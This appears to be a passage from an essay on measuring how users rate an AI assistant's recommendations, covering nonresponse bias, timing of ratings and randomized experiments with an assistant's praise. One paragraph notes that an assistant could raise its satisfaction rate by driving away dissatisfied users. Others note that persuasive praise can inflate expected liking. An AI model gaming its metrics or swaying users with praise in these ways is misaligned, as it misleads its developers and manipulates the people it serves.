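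*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports more positive results from a randomized trial of Flourish, an AI app designed for well-being, with students at several institutions. The app improved positive emotions, and students who received it did slightly better over time on loneliness and belonging, with standardized effects of only 0.03 and 0.04. The analysis included every participant, regardless of how much they used the app, so the results don't reflect only enthusiastic users.

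### Who answers, and when

Even honest ratings can mislead, because the people who give them may not be typical. Nordqvist describes a 2026 study in *Decision Support Systems* which estimated that the number of new hotel reviews in Singapore fell by 27.5% after TripAdvisor introduced AI summaries of hotel reviews. The fall was greater among highly rated reviews, and the people who still wrote reviews gave slightly lower ratings.

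Such a change can lower an average rating without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a hotel would have received reviews averaging 4.2 stars, but 27.5% of them never appear. If the missing reviews would have averaged 4.6, the rest average about 4.05. Developers who saw this drop might conclude that the summaries had disappointed guests.

The bias can also go the other way. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues compared reviews of 619 American hotels on TripAdvisor, which introduced review summaries, with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, which had none. After the summaries appeared, TripAdvisor's monthly reviews fell by 18% relative to Expedia's, and its average rating rose by 0.056 stars. The missing reviews were mainly strongly negative. Later reviews also resembled the summaries more closely, so part of the rise may be a report effect. The evidence comes from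 only these two markets, so developers can't assume that missing reviews will bias a rating in a particular direction.

Asking more people for reviews does not necessarily solve the problem. According to HKUST Business Review, hotels that joined TripAdvisor's programme for requesting reviews received 34.3% more of them, and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars. But guests wrote fewer unprompted reviews, and reviews became vaguer and less helpful.

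A better approach is to choose a random sample of users before they try the item and follow up with all of them. The response rate then limits how wrong the average can be. If 95% answer and their average is 4 stars out of 5, the average for the whole sample must lie between 3.85 and 4.05. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 37.1% of them returned about a year later. At that response rate, if those who answered gave an average of 4 stars, the average for the whole sample could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.6. The study used a statistical correction for people who did not return, but any such correction depends on assumptions about how they differ from those who did.

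Dissatisfied users may also stop using an assistant altogether, so an assistant could raise its satisfaction rate by driving them away. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023) gives an example in which 60% of users are satisfied, but a survey of active users gives a rate of 68%. This would happen if, out of 100 users, all 60 satisfied ones stayed and 12 of the 40 dissatisfied ones left, because 60 of the remaining 88 would be satisfied.

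The timing of the question matters too. Researchers often ask people to judge recommendations they haven't tried, as Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha did with 759 Americans in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (2025). People were more willing to watch a film when an AI's explanation connected it to others they had seen. But they didn't watch the film as part of the study, so it can't show whether they would have liked it. The study also measured how effective an explanation was by asking whether it helped people judge how much they would like the film, and a persuasive exaggeration could score well on that question.

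Loepp and colleagues tested how much trying an item changes its rating. In their song experiment, 21 people rated recommended songs from the title, artist and album cover, then listened and rated them again. The average rose by 0.59 stars. But the ratings given beforehand were only 0.30 stars lower than those from people who rated the songs only after listening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For films, which came with a newspaper's descriptions, ratings before and after watching were about the same. Ratings given beforehand may therefore be adequate when people have good information, but they measure expected liking, which an assistant's praise is likely to raise.

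### Objections to running these experiments

A large service can run these experiments on a small share of its recommendations. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, developers need about 390 people in each of the four wine groups, or nearly 1,600 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a selection value of 0.2 stars. That is less than 0.2% of a million recommendations. Detecting 0.1 stars would take four times as many people. Developers can also compare ratings that the same user gives under different conditions, which halves the number of ratings required if half of the variation comes from some users being more generous than others. The experiments are less practical for a small company, or for outcomes such as well-being that require weeks of follow-up.

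A more serious objection is that experiments withhold help. In the worked example, a user who gets the ordinary wine misses 0.4 stars of enjoyment that evening, and a user who gets the assistant's pick without praise misses 0.2. These losses are small, but a user choosing a medical treatment or a place to live could lose much more. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues make a similar point about loans, where randomizing predictions could mean giving borrowers random interest rates.

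Developers can often vary the praise without withholding the facts. An assistant can tell every light sleeper that guests complain about noise, then add "you will love this hotel" for a random subset of those who book it anyway. Developers can also ask users for permission to vary the assistant's wording from time to time. But users who know that the praise may be random will probably give it less weight, so the experiment may understate the usual effect of praise. When nobody knows whether praise helps users, leaving it out for some of them is not clearly a loss.

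The remaining objection is that a short experiment may give the wrong answer about long-term use. Users may learn to discount constant praise, or come to trust the assistant more and let it influence them more strongly. Developers can find out by randomly choosing a small group of users who receive recommendations without praise for several months. At the end, the assistant starts praising its picks to half of that group. Suppose the ratings in the sixth month are:

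| Users | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Have never heard praise | 3.6 |
| Hear praise for the first time | 4.1 |
| Have heard praise for six months | 3.8 |

Praise adds 0.5 stars when it is new but only 0.2 after six months, so familiarity has removed more than half of its effect. All three groups give their ratings in the same month, so a change in the season or in the shop's wines can't explain the difference. But the comparison becomes unfair if many users in one group have stopped using the assistant, so the developers should send the final survey to everyone they originally assigned, including those who left.
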